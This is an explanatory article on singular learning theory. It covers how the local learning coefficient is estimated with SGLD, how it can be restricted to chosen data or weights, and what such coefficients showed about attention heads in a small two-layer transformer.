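# Data-restricted learning coefficients and susceptibilities: tying the complexity of a neural network to its behaviors

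## The learning coefficient and how it is estimated in a trained network

Data-restricted learning coefficients and susceptibilities are two measurements that researchers use to connect a trained neural network's internal structure with the data that shaped it. Both come from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over the past 25 years. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, which describes how complex a model is. Roughly, it measures how much information it takes to specify the model's weights precisely enough to preserve its performance.

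A single complexity number for a whole language model doesn't show how complex any one of its behaviors is. The same network closes brackets, finishes common words, repeats a surname from earlier in the text, and predicts differently in a legal contract than in a Python script. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied which components of a model develop in response to which structure in the data. A data-restricted learning coefficient measures complexity on a chosen part of the data. A susceptibility measures how a part of the network responds when the mix of data shifts. Both are variations on the ordinary learning coefficient and on one method of estimating it by random sampling.

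### Loss, the posterior and singular models

A neural network is a function with a long list w of d adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative log probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give lower loss. Lₙ(w) is the average over n samples, and L(w) is the average over the whole data distribution. The loss as a function of the weights is called the loss landscape, and training changes the weights in noisy steps that generally lower the loss.

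Bayesian statistics keeps a probability distribution over all w instead of settling on one. It starts from a prior φ(w), and after n samples the posterior density is proportional to exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w). As n grows, settings with higher loss become exponentially less probable relative to those with lower loss. Nobody trains a large network this way, but Watanabe's theorems describe the posterior.

Much of classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different weights always give different predictions and that every small change in the weights changes the predictions to first order (technically, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). Near its best weights, a regular model has a bowl-shaped loss, and the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around the bottom. A model that violates either condition is singular, and neural networks violate both. For example, doubling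 the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss with two weights, (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the minimum is a line of points. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of the loss in each direction. In this example its eigenvalues are 4 across the line and 0 along it. Large networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

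In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to Filan that the theory is interesting because different regions of the landscape have different kinds and amounts of degeneracy (ways of moving the weights without changing the function). He said this is because solutions in those regions model the data in qualitatively different ways. If every solution had the same flat directions, one could discard them once and go back to classical statistics, but since they vary, a useful complexity measure has to reflect these differences.

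### Complexity as a rate of shrinking volume

The learning coefficient does so by measuring volume. Take a minimum w₀ of the loss and a small ball of weights around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As the tolerance ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks. Watanabe proved that it shrinks like a power of ε, up to a logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

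The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The integer m is the multiplicity. In the simple cases, m equals 1 and the logarithm disappears.

Three cases show how the exponent behaves.

- One weight with loss w². The loss stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). So λ = 1/2.
- One weight with loss w⁴. The interval now has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For small ε it is much longer than the first interval: at ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.2 and 0.02.
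- d weights with loss w₁² + … + w_d². The low-loss region is a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2, one half for each independent quadratic direction.

A weight that does not affect the loss contributes 0 to λ. Murfet's example in the interview has ten weights and a loss that is a sum of eight squares, which gives λ = 8/2 = 4. The loss (u + v)² has two weights, but its minima form a sloping line and λ is 1/2. One can therefore think of λ as half an effective number of weights, where a direction in which the loss is flatter than quadratic near its minimum counts as less than one weight.

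The learning coefficient λ does not depend on the steepness of the valley. The loss 100w² has a narrower valley than w², but the length of the interval where the loss is below ε scales as ε^(1/2) for both, so λ is 1/2 for both. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, warn against picturing λ as the breadth of a basin. The Hessian distinguishes 100w² from w². Unlike the learning coefficient, though, it does not distinguish w⁴ from the loss for a weight that does nothing, because the second derivative at zero is 0 in both cases.

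The learning coefficient λ can also be interpreted in bits. Specifying the low-loss region inside the ball takes −log₂ of the fraction of the ball that the region fills. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) shows that halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to this description. A model with a high λ is complex in the sense that each further gain in precision takes many more bits.

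### The free energy formula

Volume matters to a Bayesian because the posterior adds up probability over regions. A region with slightly worse loss can hold more total probability than a better one if far more of its weights are nearly as good as its best. The quantity that keeps this account is the free energy of a region, minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) over it. Lower free energy means more posterior probability. Watanabe's free energy formula gives its value for large n:

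Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. In a regular model λ is d/2, so each weight adds half of log n to the second term, which is the same for every solution. In a singular model the second term varies between solutions. Because the first term grows in proportion to n and the second only logarithmically, the posterior can shift from a simple solution to a more complex and more accurate one as n increases, sometimes abruptly.

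The formula concerns Bayesian learning, and Murfet says in the interview that there is no rigorous justification for applying its prediction to training by gradient descent. He treats that extension as a guess that experiments can test. The learning coefficient itself doesn't depend on this guess, because it describes the loss landscape around a point regardless of how training got there.

### From the definition to an estimate

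Watanabe's original coefficient concerns the best solution in the entire weight space. Later work relies on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau and colleagues defined by applying the same volume scaling in a small neighborhood of one trained set of weights. The LLC also depends on the data distribution, because the distribution determines the loss. In a regular model the exponent is d/2 regardless of the data, but in a singular model, changing the data can change which directions are flat.

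Nobody can compute V(ε) directly in millions of dimensions. The LLC estimator gets at the exponent by moving the weights at random near w₀ and seeing how much the loss goes up. The random draws come from a localized posterior, with density proportional to

exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖² )

which favors weights with low loss that also lie close to the trained ones. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of Lₙ(w) over the draws − Lₙ(w₀) )

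Without the γ term, this estimate gives the right number for the first two cases above. With loss w², the draws follow a Gaussian of variance 1/(2nβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. With loss w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. The estimate is smaller for w⁴ because it measures average excess loss, which is lower even though the draws spread farther from the minimum.

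The number of samples n and the inverse temperature β always appear as the product nβ, which acts as an effective number of samples. A large nβ confines the draws to the very bottom of the valley. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, because at that temperature the average loss under the posterior matches the free energy in its leading terms. For the small language model described below, with five million training contexts, this would make nβ more than 300,000. Hoogland and colleagues found such large values awkward in practice, because they force the sampler to take tiny steps in which the gradient outweighs the noise. They replaced n with the sampling batch size m, which gives nβ = m/log m, or 21.7 for batches of 100.

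The localization strength γ acts as a spring that ties the draws to w₀. Without it the sampler could drift off to a different and better minimum, and the estimate would come out negative. The spring has a cost, which Ji and colleagues make explicit for a purely quadratic loss. In terms of γ, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

instead of a full ½. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the settings for the small language model, a direction of curvature 4.6 counts for half of what it should, and much flatter directions hardly count at all. An estimate made this way counts the directions that are steep on a scale that the settings fix, whereas the definition takes ε all the way to zero.

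The draws themselves come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent with noise added. The sampler starts at w₀ and repeats one step:

w ← w − (η/2) · ( nβ ∇Lₘ(w) + γ (w − w₀) ) + noise

Here Lₘ is the loss on a fresh batch of m samples, ∇Lₘ is its gradient, and η is a small step size. The first term in the bracket moves the weights toward lower loss, and the second pulls them back toward their trained values. The Gaussian noise has variance η in every coordinate and keeps the chain from settling at a minimum. After each step, the program stores the batch loss, which it has already computed for the gradient. The average in the estimator is the mean of these stored losses over several independent chains.

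For each checkpoint of the small language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps with η = 0.001. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step. Estimating the whole curve over training took around 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while training the model took about 6 hours. They also reset the random seed before each estimate so that every estimate used the same batches and noise, which smooths the curve.

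Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the exact values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. For a transformer, the true LLC is unknown, and Wang and colleagues defend only the ordering of their estimates. Comparing estimates can still be informative. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different settings, the training loss fell to zero in most runs and so could not be used to distinguish them, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on new images.

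### The small transformer behind most of the experiments

Ji and colleagues report that researchers have since applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. But most of what is known about individual components comes from one much smaller design, which Hoogland and colleagues trained and Wang and colleagues reused. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then used the same design to introduce susceptibilities.

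It is a two-layer, attention-only version of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. For each position in the text it keeps a vector of 256 numbers, called the residual stream. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the vector. Each layer has eight heads, with roughly 33,000 weights per head. More than three quarters of the network's 3,355,016 weights are in the two tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities. The vocabulary has 5,000 tokens and derives from the GPT-2 tokenizer, which has about 50,000. The context is 1,024 tokens long. The network was trained for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens from a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes source code.

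This design is small enough for people to work out what its heads do. The best-known type is the induction head, which continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a story contains the name Dursley, which the tokenizer cuts into "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "ley" is marked "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of "ley". The two kinds of head together form the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues define the corresponding pattern in text as a pair of tokens u, v, followed by any stretch of text and then u, v again, where v follows u at most 5% of the time in general. The 5% limit excludes pairs in which a network could predict v from u alone.

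Heads can also store multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, usually three or four in this work. The tokens need not be adjacent. For example, an opening bracket and its closing bracket can belong to the same multigram even with other words between them. Wang and colleagues sort the 16 heads into previous-token heads, current-token heads (which attend mainly to their own position), induction heads, and the rest, which they call multigram heads.

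The evidence for that last label comes from ablation, the usual way of testing what a component does. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the loss rises and on which tokens. Removing a multigram head tends to worsen the prediction of multigrams most. Ablation can understate a component's role, since other heads may do the same job and compensate for its removal.

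Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training and divided the run into stages wherever the smoothed LLC curve went flat. They then looked for changes in the network that coincided with the stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the network acquires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow which |
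| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No marked change found |

Several kinds of evidence support the last column. Near the end of LM1, the network's predictions come closest to pure bigram statistics. Zeroing the positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text, barely changes the loss before step 900 but raises it afterward. During LM4, two heads in the second layer begin to attend as induction heads should, and the network's predictions of the 500th token in a text improve relative to those of the 50th. When training was repeated from other random starting points, stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs, and LM5 split further in three of them.

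LM3 is the unusual stage because the loss and the estimated LLC both fall, which means that the network gets better and simpler at once. In the usual account of the free energy trade-off, complexity rises as loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible but leave the question open. The LLC curve could not have answered it, since it has one value per checkpoint for all 3.4 million weights and all of the text together. To learn what happened in any stage, they had to run separate tests for bigrams, positions and individual heads.

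## Restricting the learning coefficient to chosen data and chosen weights

Wang and colleagues restrict the LLC to chosen data by replacing the training distribution q with another distribution q′, and to chosen weights by letting only one component's weights move while the others stay at their trained values. For instance, in a network trained on the Pile, they can estimate the complexity of a single attention head on source code alone.

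Neither change requires new theory, because a learning coefficient needs only a loss and a space of weights.

### The definition

Split the trained weights w₀ into v₀, the weights in the chosen component C, and u₀, all the rest. Write L′ for the loss on q′. Take a neighborhood of v₀ small enough that no v in it gives a lower loss L′(u₀, v) than v₀ does. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part where L′(u₀, v) exceeds L′(u₀, v₀) by less than ε. The restricted coefficient is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of

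λ(w₀; C, q′) = − log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ]

This is the same exponent as before, written as the number of extra bits needed when the tolerance halves. Any logarithmic factor in V(ε) does not affect the result, because the ratio of its values at ε/2 and ε goes to 1 as ε goes to 0.

| Coefficient | Weights that vary | Data that define the loss | Name in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC | All | q | LLC |
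| Data-restricted | All | q′ | Data-refined LLC |
| Weight-restricted | Only C | q | Weight-refined LLC |
| Restricted in both ways | Only C | q′ | Weight- and data-refined LLC |

Jesse Hoogland, who helped introduce these variants, says in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* that the group has used both "refined" and "restricted" for them.

Wang and colleagues interpret the weight-restricted coefficient as the information a component holds about all the patterns in the training data. Restricting the data as well should leave only the information about the patterns in q′. The researcher has to choose q′ in advance, and a badly chosen q′ will mix several behaviors or miss part of one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a method that avoids this choice. It searches for directions in weight space that can be removed on some inputs without harm, which also identifies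 the relevant subsets of the data.

### Changes to the estimator

The estimator keeps its form. Its random draws now come from a localized posterior over the component's weights only, with density proportional to

exp( −nβ L′ₙ(u₀, v) − (γ/2) ‖v − v₀‖² )

The estimate is again nβ times the average excess loss over the draws, now with the loss on q′. In practice, Wang and colleagues run SGLD as usual and project each step onto C, discarding the part that would change any other weight. They use batches from q′ to compute both the sampling gradients and the averaged losses. Sampling with the training data and then averaging the loss on q′ would instead measure how much the loss on q′ increases under weight changes that keep the training loss low.

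The posterior depends on both the component and the data, so each combination needs its own chains. Covering 16 heads on two datasets takes 32 sets of chains per checkpoint. Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 draws each, with nβ = 30 and γ = 200. At those settings, a direction contributes half of its exact value when its curvature is about 6.7. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for the whole network, that curvature is 4.6, so estimates from the two studies are not on a common scale.

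### Why restricted values do not add up

A data-restricted coefficient can be treated as one behavior's share of the network's total complexity only in some cases. Suppose a model with two weights sees two types of data, A and B, in equal amounts, and its trained weights are w₁ = w₂ = 0.

Let the loss on A be w₁² and the loss on B be w₂⁴. On A alone, the region with loss below ε is a strip with |w₁| < ε^(1/2) and w₂ free, so its area shrinks like ε^(1/2) and the restricted coefficient is 1/2. On B alone, the strip has |w₂| < ε^(1/4), so the coefficient is 1/4. The loss on all the data is the average of the two, so it is low only when both weights are small. The area then shrinks like ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/4), and the coefficient is 3/4. Here the coefficients for A and B do add up to the coefficient for all the data. Wang and colleagues cite a result of Watanabe's that guarantees this whenever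 the loss splits into a sum of functions of separate weights.

Now let the loss be w₁² on both types. Each restricted coefficient is 1/2, and they sum to 1. But the average loss is also w₁², so the coefficient for the whole is only 1/2. The sum is too large because both behaviors depend on the same constraint on w₁, which it counts twice.

| Loss on A | Loss on B | λ on A | λ on B | λ on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
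| w₁² | w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| w₁² | w₁⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| w₁² | w₁² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₁² | (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first two rows have identical restricted values but different totals, and so do the last two. The coefficients of the individual behaviors therefore don't determine the coefficient of the pair, which has to be measured as well. In the last row the values add up even though w₁ affects both losses, because A constrains the direction w₁ and B constrains the independent direction w₁ + w₂. Additivity fails when A and B share a direction in weight space. We should expect a lot of this sharing in a transformer, where all text passes through the same heads and token tables.

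Wang and colleagues report a result that fits this expectation. They let all the weights vary and estimated data-restricted coefficients on web text, simple stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and several programming languages. Except on the programming languages, the curves over training resembled the ordinary LLC curve shifted up or down. Extensive sharing of weights would produce such curves, but similar curves do not prove that the same weights are responsible.

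Weight-restricted coefficients do not add up either. Their sum can be larger or smaller than the coefficient for all the weights together. With the loss (u + v)², the coefficient is 1/2 whether only u varies, only v varies, or both vary, so the sum is too large. With the loss u²v² at u = v = 0, moving either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, so both weight-restricted coefficients are 0, while the coefficient for the pair is 1/2. Similarly, two heads that matter only in combination could each look simple when measured alone.

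If the trained weights minimize the loss on each type of data, the coefficient on the whole dataset is at least as large as the coefficient on any one type. Suppose type A makes up a fraction p of the data. The excess loss on the whole dataset is then at least p times the excess loss on A, so any weights within ε of the best overall loss are within ε/p of the best loss on A. The factor 1/p is constant, so it does not change the exponent that defines the coefficient.

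Wang and colleagues predicted that an induction head would have a higher coefficient on code than on the full training distribution, because code repeats syntax and variable names, and their estimates were higher on code. But if the training distribution includes code like this and the trained weights minimize the loss on both, the exact coefficient cannot be higher on code.

The localization strength γ may explain this. If a direction has curvature 20 on code and 0 elsewhere, and code is a tenth of the training data, then its curvature on the full mix is 2. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the formula from Ji and colleagues gives this direction a contribution of 0.375 on code and 0.115 on the mix, although its exact contribution is 1/2 in both cases. A higher estimate on code can thus mean that moving the head's weights raises the loss more steeply on code than on the mix, which is still useful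 evidence that the head matters for code. Wang and colleagues describe the result in terms of how strongly perturbations of each head affect the loss.

### When the trained weights do not minimize the restricted loss

The main theoretical weakness of data restriction is the requirement that no nearby weights give a lower loss on q′. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on q. At a minimum of that average, the slope of the overall loss is zero, but the slopes on different types of data may be nonzero and cancel out. If the slope on q′ is nonzero, some nearby weights give a lower loss on q′, and the requirement fails.

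Consider a model with one weight w that predicts the number w for every input. The correct answer is 1 for half of the inputs (type A) and −1 for the other half (type B). With squared error, the loss is (w − 1)² on A and (w + 1)² on B. Their average is w² + 1, so training ends at w₀ = 0, where the ordinary LLC is 1/2. If we restrict the data to A, the loss is (w − 1)², which slopes downward at 0 toward its minimum at w = 1.

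The definition doesn't apply at such a point, because every neighborhood of 0 contains weights that have lower loss on A. It would not help to drop the requirement and measure the volume where the loss is within ε of its value at w₀. Wherever the slope is nonzero, this region is a thin slab whose thickness is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1 regardless of how many weights the model has or what it has learned.

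The estimator, on the other hand, still returns a number. Set nβ = 10 and γ = 10. The draws have density proportional to

exp( −10(w − 1)² − 5w² )

which is a Gaussian with mean 2/3 and variance 1/30. The loss at w₀ is 1. The average loss over the draws is (2/3 − 1)² + 1/30, or about 0.144. The estimate is therefore

10 · (0.144 − 1) ≈ −8.6

A learning coefficient is always positive, so this negative estimate can't be a measure of complexity. The random spread of the draws contributes +0.33, which is what the estimator would return at a true minimum with these settings. Their drift toward w = 1 contributes −8.9.

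A negative estimate at least makes the problem obvious. If the best weight for A were 0.1 instead of 1, the same calculation would give 0.24 instead of 0.33, which looks like an ordinary estimate for a slightly simpler behavior. In a network with millions of weights, the estimate sums the effects of spread and drift over all directions, so a positive total does not show that drift is absent.

Raising γ doesn't solve the problem either. At γ = 1,000 the estimate shrinks to −0.38, but the useful contribution also falls from 0.33 to 0.01.

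In experiments for *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) obtained negative estimates of the ordinary LLC when a poorly chosen step size let the sampler escape to a state with lower loss. For their more careful estimates, they discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. That filter works when escapes are rare, but in the one-weight example nearly every draw has a lower loss than w₀, so it would discard all the chains.

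The size of the mismatch in a language model depends on how well the network can tell the types of data apart. A network that recognizes code from its context can predict differently on code and on prose, and it may come close to minimizing both losses at once. The two losses are more likely to conflict when the context is ambiguous, the network is too small to predict both types well, or training is incomplete. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to check whether the weights are at a minimum of even the training loss, and that most checkpoints during training probably are not.

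Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, describe a mismatch of this kind that fades during training. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to predict, cell by cell, square grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. The training data mixed grids with values of a density parameter h from 0.35 to 0.6. They measured how the average loss near the trained weights responds to a small change in h. Early in training, the response was negative below about 0.475 and positive above it, which they interpret as the model fitting the middle of the training range best. The response shrank toward zero at every density as training went on. This is encouraging for data restriction at the end of training, at least when the data vary along one simple parameter, but less so for early checkpoints.

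### Shifting the data only slightly

One remedy is to replace only part of q with q′. Baker and colleagues use (1 − δ)q + δq′ with δ = 0.1, so nine tenths of the data still come from q. They reason that the trained weights are more likely to be a local minimum of the loss when the data distribution is close to q.

In the one-weight example, shifting the data by δ toward type A changes the loss to (w − δ)² plus a constant, so the minimum moves from 0 to δ. For δ = 0.1 the estimate is 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the unshifted data and −8.6 for A alone. The error from drift is proportional to δ², so δ = 0.01 would lower the estimate by only 0.0009.

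However, the result no longer measures complexity on q′. An estimate for data that are 90% ordinary will be close to the ordinary LLC, and only the small difference between the two carries information about q′. Dividing that difference by δ gives the rate at which the coefficient changes as the data move toward q′. Baker and colleagues relate this rate to susceptibilities. The rate can be positive, zero or negative, and it is not a number of bits. The division also magnifies any sampling error in the difference, tenfold at δ = 0.1.

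Comparisons between datasets also become harder. If legal text differs from the training mix much more than web text does, a 10% shift toward legal text is a larger change than a 10% shift toward web text. Baker and colleagues point out that this makes the scale of a shift arbitrary, and advise against reading much into differences in magnitude between shifts.

### Taking another model's predictions as the target

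Sometimes no collection of text isolates the behavior of interest. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much information the heads hold about simple multigrams, the kind that a one-layer transformer can predict. All natural text also contains more complicated patterns, so they trained a one-layer transformer M and used its predictions as the target. In the AXRP interview, Hoogland describes M as a reference for how a model that predicts such token sequences behaves.

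In the resulting loss, the contexts x are token sequences and M(x) is the reference model's distribution over the next token. Writing f_w(x) for the distribution that the network predicts with weights w, the loss is

L_M(w) = average over x of KL( M(x) ‖ f_w(x) )

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. It takes less computation than sampling tokens from M and computing the usual loss on them, and on average the two differ only by an amount that does not depend on w.

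This lets us choose a behavior rather than a genre of text, but it does not ensure that the trained weights are at a minimum of L_M. The two-layer network was trained on real text, and the weights that best predict real text are generally not the ones that best imitate M. The mismatch should be smallest early in training. According to Wang and colleagues, the two-layer network behaves much like a one-layer network for a period, then begins to diverge from it around stage LM3. From then on, the sampler may be able to reduce L_M by moving the weights back toward one-layer behavior, which would lower the estimate.

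Some of the heads' estimates begin to fall at LM3. Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of information about simple multigrams. Drift could also produce a fall at this point in training, so their interpretation needs support from the ablation experiments they ran.

### Measuring departure from the trained network

The minimum problem disappears if the trained network itself takes the place of the reference model. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a behavioral loss, which compares the network's outputs at weights w with its outputs at the trained weights w₀:

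L_B(w) = average over inputs x of ‖ f_w(x) − f_{w₀}(x) ‖²

This loss is never negative and is zero at w₀, so the trained weights are a global minimum. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the squared distance. They average over the training data, but taking the inputs from q′ gives a data-restricted version in which the trained weights are still a minimum. In the one-weight example, the behavioral loss on type A is (w − 0)² = w². With nβ = γ = 10, the estimate is 0.33, and the exact coefficient is 1/2.

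The behavioral loss can also distinguish functions that have the same ordinary loss. Suppose a change in the weights improves predictions on some texts and worsens them on others by the same amount. The network now computes a different function, so the behavioral loss goes up, but the average loss stays the same, so the change counts as harmless in the ordinary LLC.

The behavioral coefficient loses the connection to correct answers. In the one-weight example, the network predicts 0 on type A, where the answer is 1, and the coefficient would be the same if the answer were 0 or 1,000. It measures how complex the network's behavior on q′ is, whether or not the network has learned anything true about q′, so a network that produces elaborate nonsense on q′ would have a high coefficient. With the divergence version, the free energy formula instead describes a Bayesian learner whose training data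 come from the trained network's own predictions.

Behavioral coefficients are also not directly comparable with ordinary ones. The behavioral coefficient can be lower than the one for the training loss, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it must be equal or higher because reproducing a function exactly is a stricter demand than matching its average loss. For example, if a model predicts w² when the correct answer is always −1, its training loss is (w² + 1)². This is lowest at w = 0 and rises by about 2w² nearby, so the coefficient is 1/2. The behavioral loss is (w² − 0)² = w⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the weights that reach exactly zero excess loss, but the coefficient depends on how fast the loss rises around those weights.

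Under the behavioral loss, the coefficients on parts of the data still don't sum to the coefficient on the whole. In the example with answers 1 and −1, the behavioral loss is w² on A, on B and on both together, so all three coefficients are 1/2. But since the trained weights now minimize the loss on every type of data, the exact coefficient on a part cannot exceed the coefficient on the whole.

A choice of scale remains. Bushnaq and colleagues regard a trained network as an algorithm plus some noise that training has not removed, and they do not want a complexity measure to include the noise. They therefore drop the limit in which ε goes to zero and measure the exponent at a finite tolerance:

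λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small constant c. For c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. When the tolerance ε is far above 0.0001, the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/4, and when ε is far below 0.0001, the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) approaches 1/2. They define the effective parameter count at noise scale ε as twice this coefficient, computed with the behavioral loss.

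They leave open how to choose the tolerance ε, but suggest basing it on the question being studied. For example, one could train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and use the variation between them to set ε. SGLD estimates already involve a similar choice through nβ and γ. The choice matters more with restricted data, because a tolerance that suits the full training mix may be too coarse or too fine for the loss on q′.

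## What restricted coefficients showed about attention heads

Wang and colleagues estimated restricted coefficients for all 16 heads of the small transformer at checkpoints throughout training. They asked whether heads with different jobs have different coefficients, and whether a head's coefficients on particular kinds of text show what it specializes in. Each head's label gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

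To answer these questions, the researchers needed another way to find out what each head does. They identified the previous-token, current-token and induction heads mainly from where those heads attend. They also replaced each head's output with its average and, from 100,000 text samples, kept the 1,000 token predictions whose loss rose most. A program checked whether each prediction fit an induction pattern, a bracket pattern (including quotation marks and pairs such as "neither" and "nor"), a sequence with gaps or an unbroken sequence, in that order. The researchers then inspected examples by hand.

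| Type | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | none |
| Current-token | 0:5 | none |
| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram, brackets | 0:7 | 1:3, 1:5 |
| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 |

These labels describe the heads at the end of training. Several heads do something else earlier.

### Curves over training

The heads' weight-restricted coefficients follow similar curves at first and then separate. Heads of the same type tend to have curves with similar heights, shapes and turning points. Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on the curves without using the type labels. In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four clusters, the multigram heads split into pairs, one of which contained the two bracket heads, 1:3 and 1:5.

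The clusters match the head types less closely in the first layer. Splitting the heads into two clusters puts head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads instead of the other multigram heads. Its behavior earlier in training may explain this. At step 8,500 it spread its attention over the spaces between words, and it became an ordinary multigram head only later.

The match between clusters and types is informative because the type labels came from attention patterns and ablation, not from the coefficients. But it is a weak statistical test, because each layer has only eight curves, the researchers chose the number of clusters by looking at the plots, and the standard scores for cluster quality were not a useful guide. The clustering algorithms received each head's curve on source code as well as its curve on the training data. Hoogland says in the AXRP interview that other techniques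 could probably sort the heads too.

Wang and colleagues trained three more networks from other random starting points and found mostly the same result. Each new network had one current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, and the rest were multigram heads. Clusters fitted to the original network classified most of the new heads correctly, but in one network a previous-token head fell in the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out from the other heads.

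The curves for single heads also help explain a puzzling drop in the estimated complexity of the whole network during stage LM3, when the loss is also falling. In all four networks, the coefficients of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2. This suggests that these heads account for some of the drop, though weight-restricted coefficients do not add up to the coefficient of the whole network. The fall in these heads is also more consistent across networks than the drop in the whole network, since some of the four have no LM3. Hoogland and colleagues had found LM3 in all five of their runs.

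### Memorized multigrams and the height of a curve

For each multigram head, Wang and colleagues counted the distinct patterns among its 1,000 most affected predictions. Heads with more patterns tended to have higher coefficients at the end of training, most clearly in the second layer. A short rule can describe each of the second-layer heads with low coefficients. For example, bracket patterns explain 98% of the predictions for head 1:5. Head 1:0, by contrast, handles the thousands place in prices, hyphenated phrases such as "first-ever", and spans of time that end in "ago".

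One would hope for this result from a measure of complexity, since a long list of sequences takes more information to specify than a single rule. Wang and colleagues expected the coefficient to sort heads by complexity, but they write that its relation to head types and multigram counts was not obvious beforehand. Hoogland mentions a similar correlation outside language. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob varied how much a network had to memorize, and the learning coefficient of the whole network changed with it.

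However, a high coefficient may also reflect a head's importance. In a resampling ablation, the experimenter replaces a head's output with its output on other, randomly chosen text. Ranking the heads by how much this raised the final loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by their coefficients. Ranking them by the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvatures in all directions, gave a similar order. The estimator responds to steepness at the settings used here, so a head could score high because it stores many multigrams or because the loss is very sensitive to the ones it stores. The values at the end of training aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

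The measures differ more over the course of training. The Hessian trace of the whole network changes at some of the stage boundaries, but it doesn't separate LM2 from LM3, and it keeps rising after LM4, when the LLC has mostly leveled off. The traces for single heads are noisy, and the one for induction head 1:6 looks much like those of the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their introduction to the comparison, which says that the LLC consistently outperforms the Hessian measures. They call both their estimates of the Hessian's rank and the traces on code inconclusive, and they mostly compared the curves by eye.

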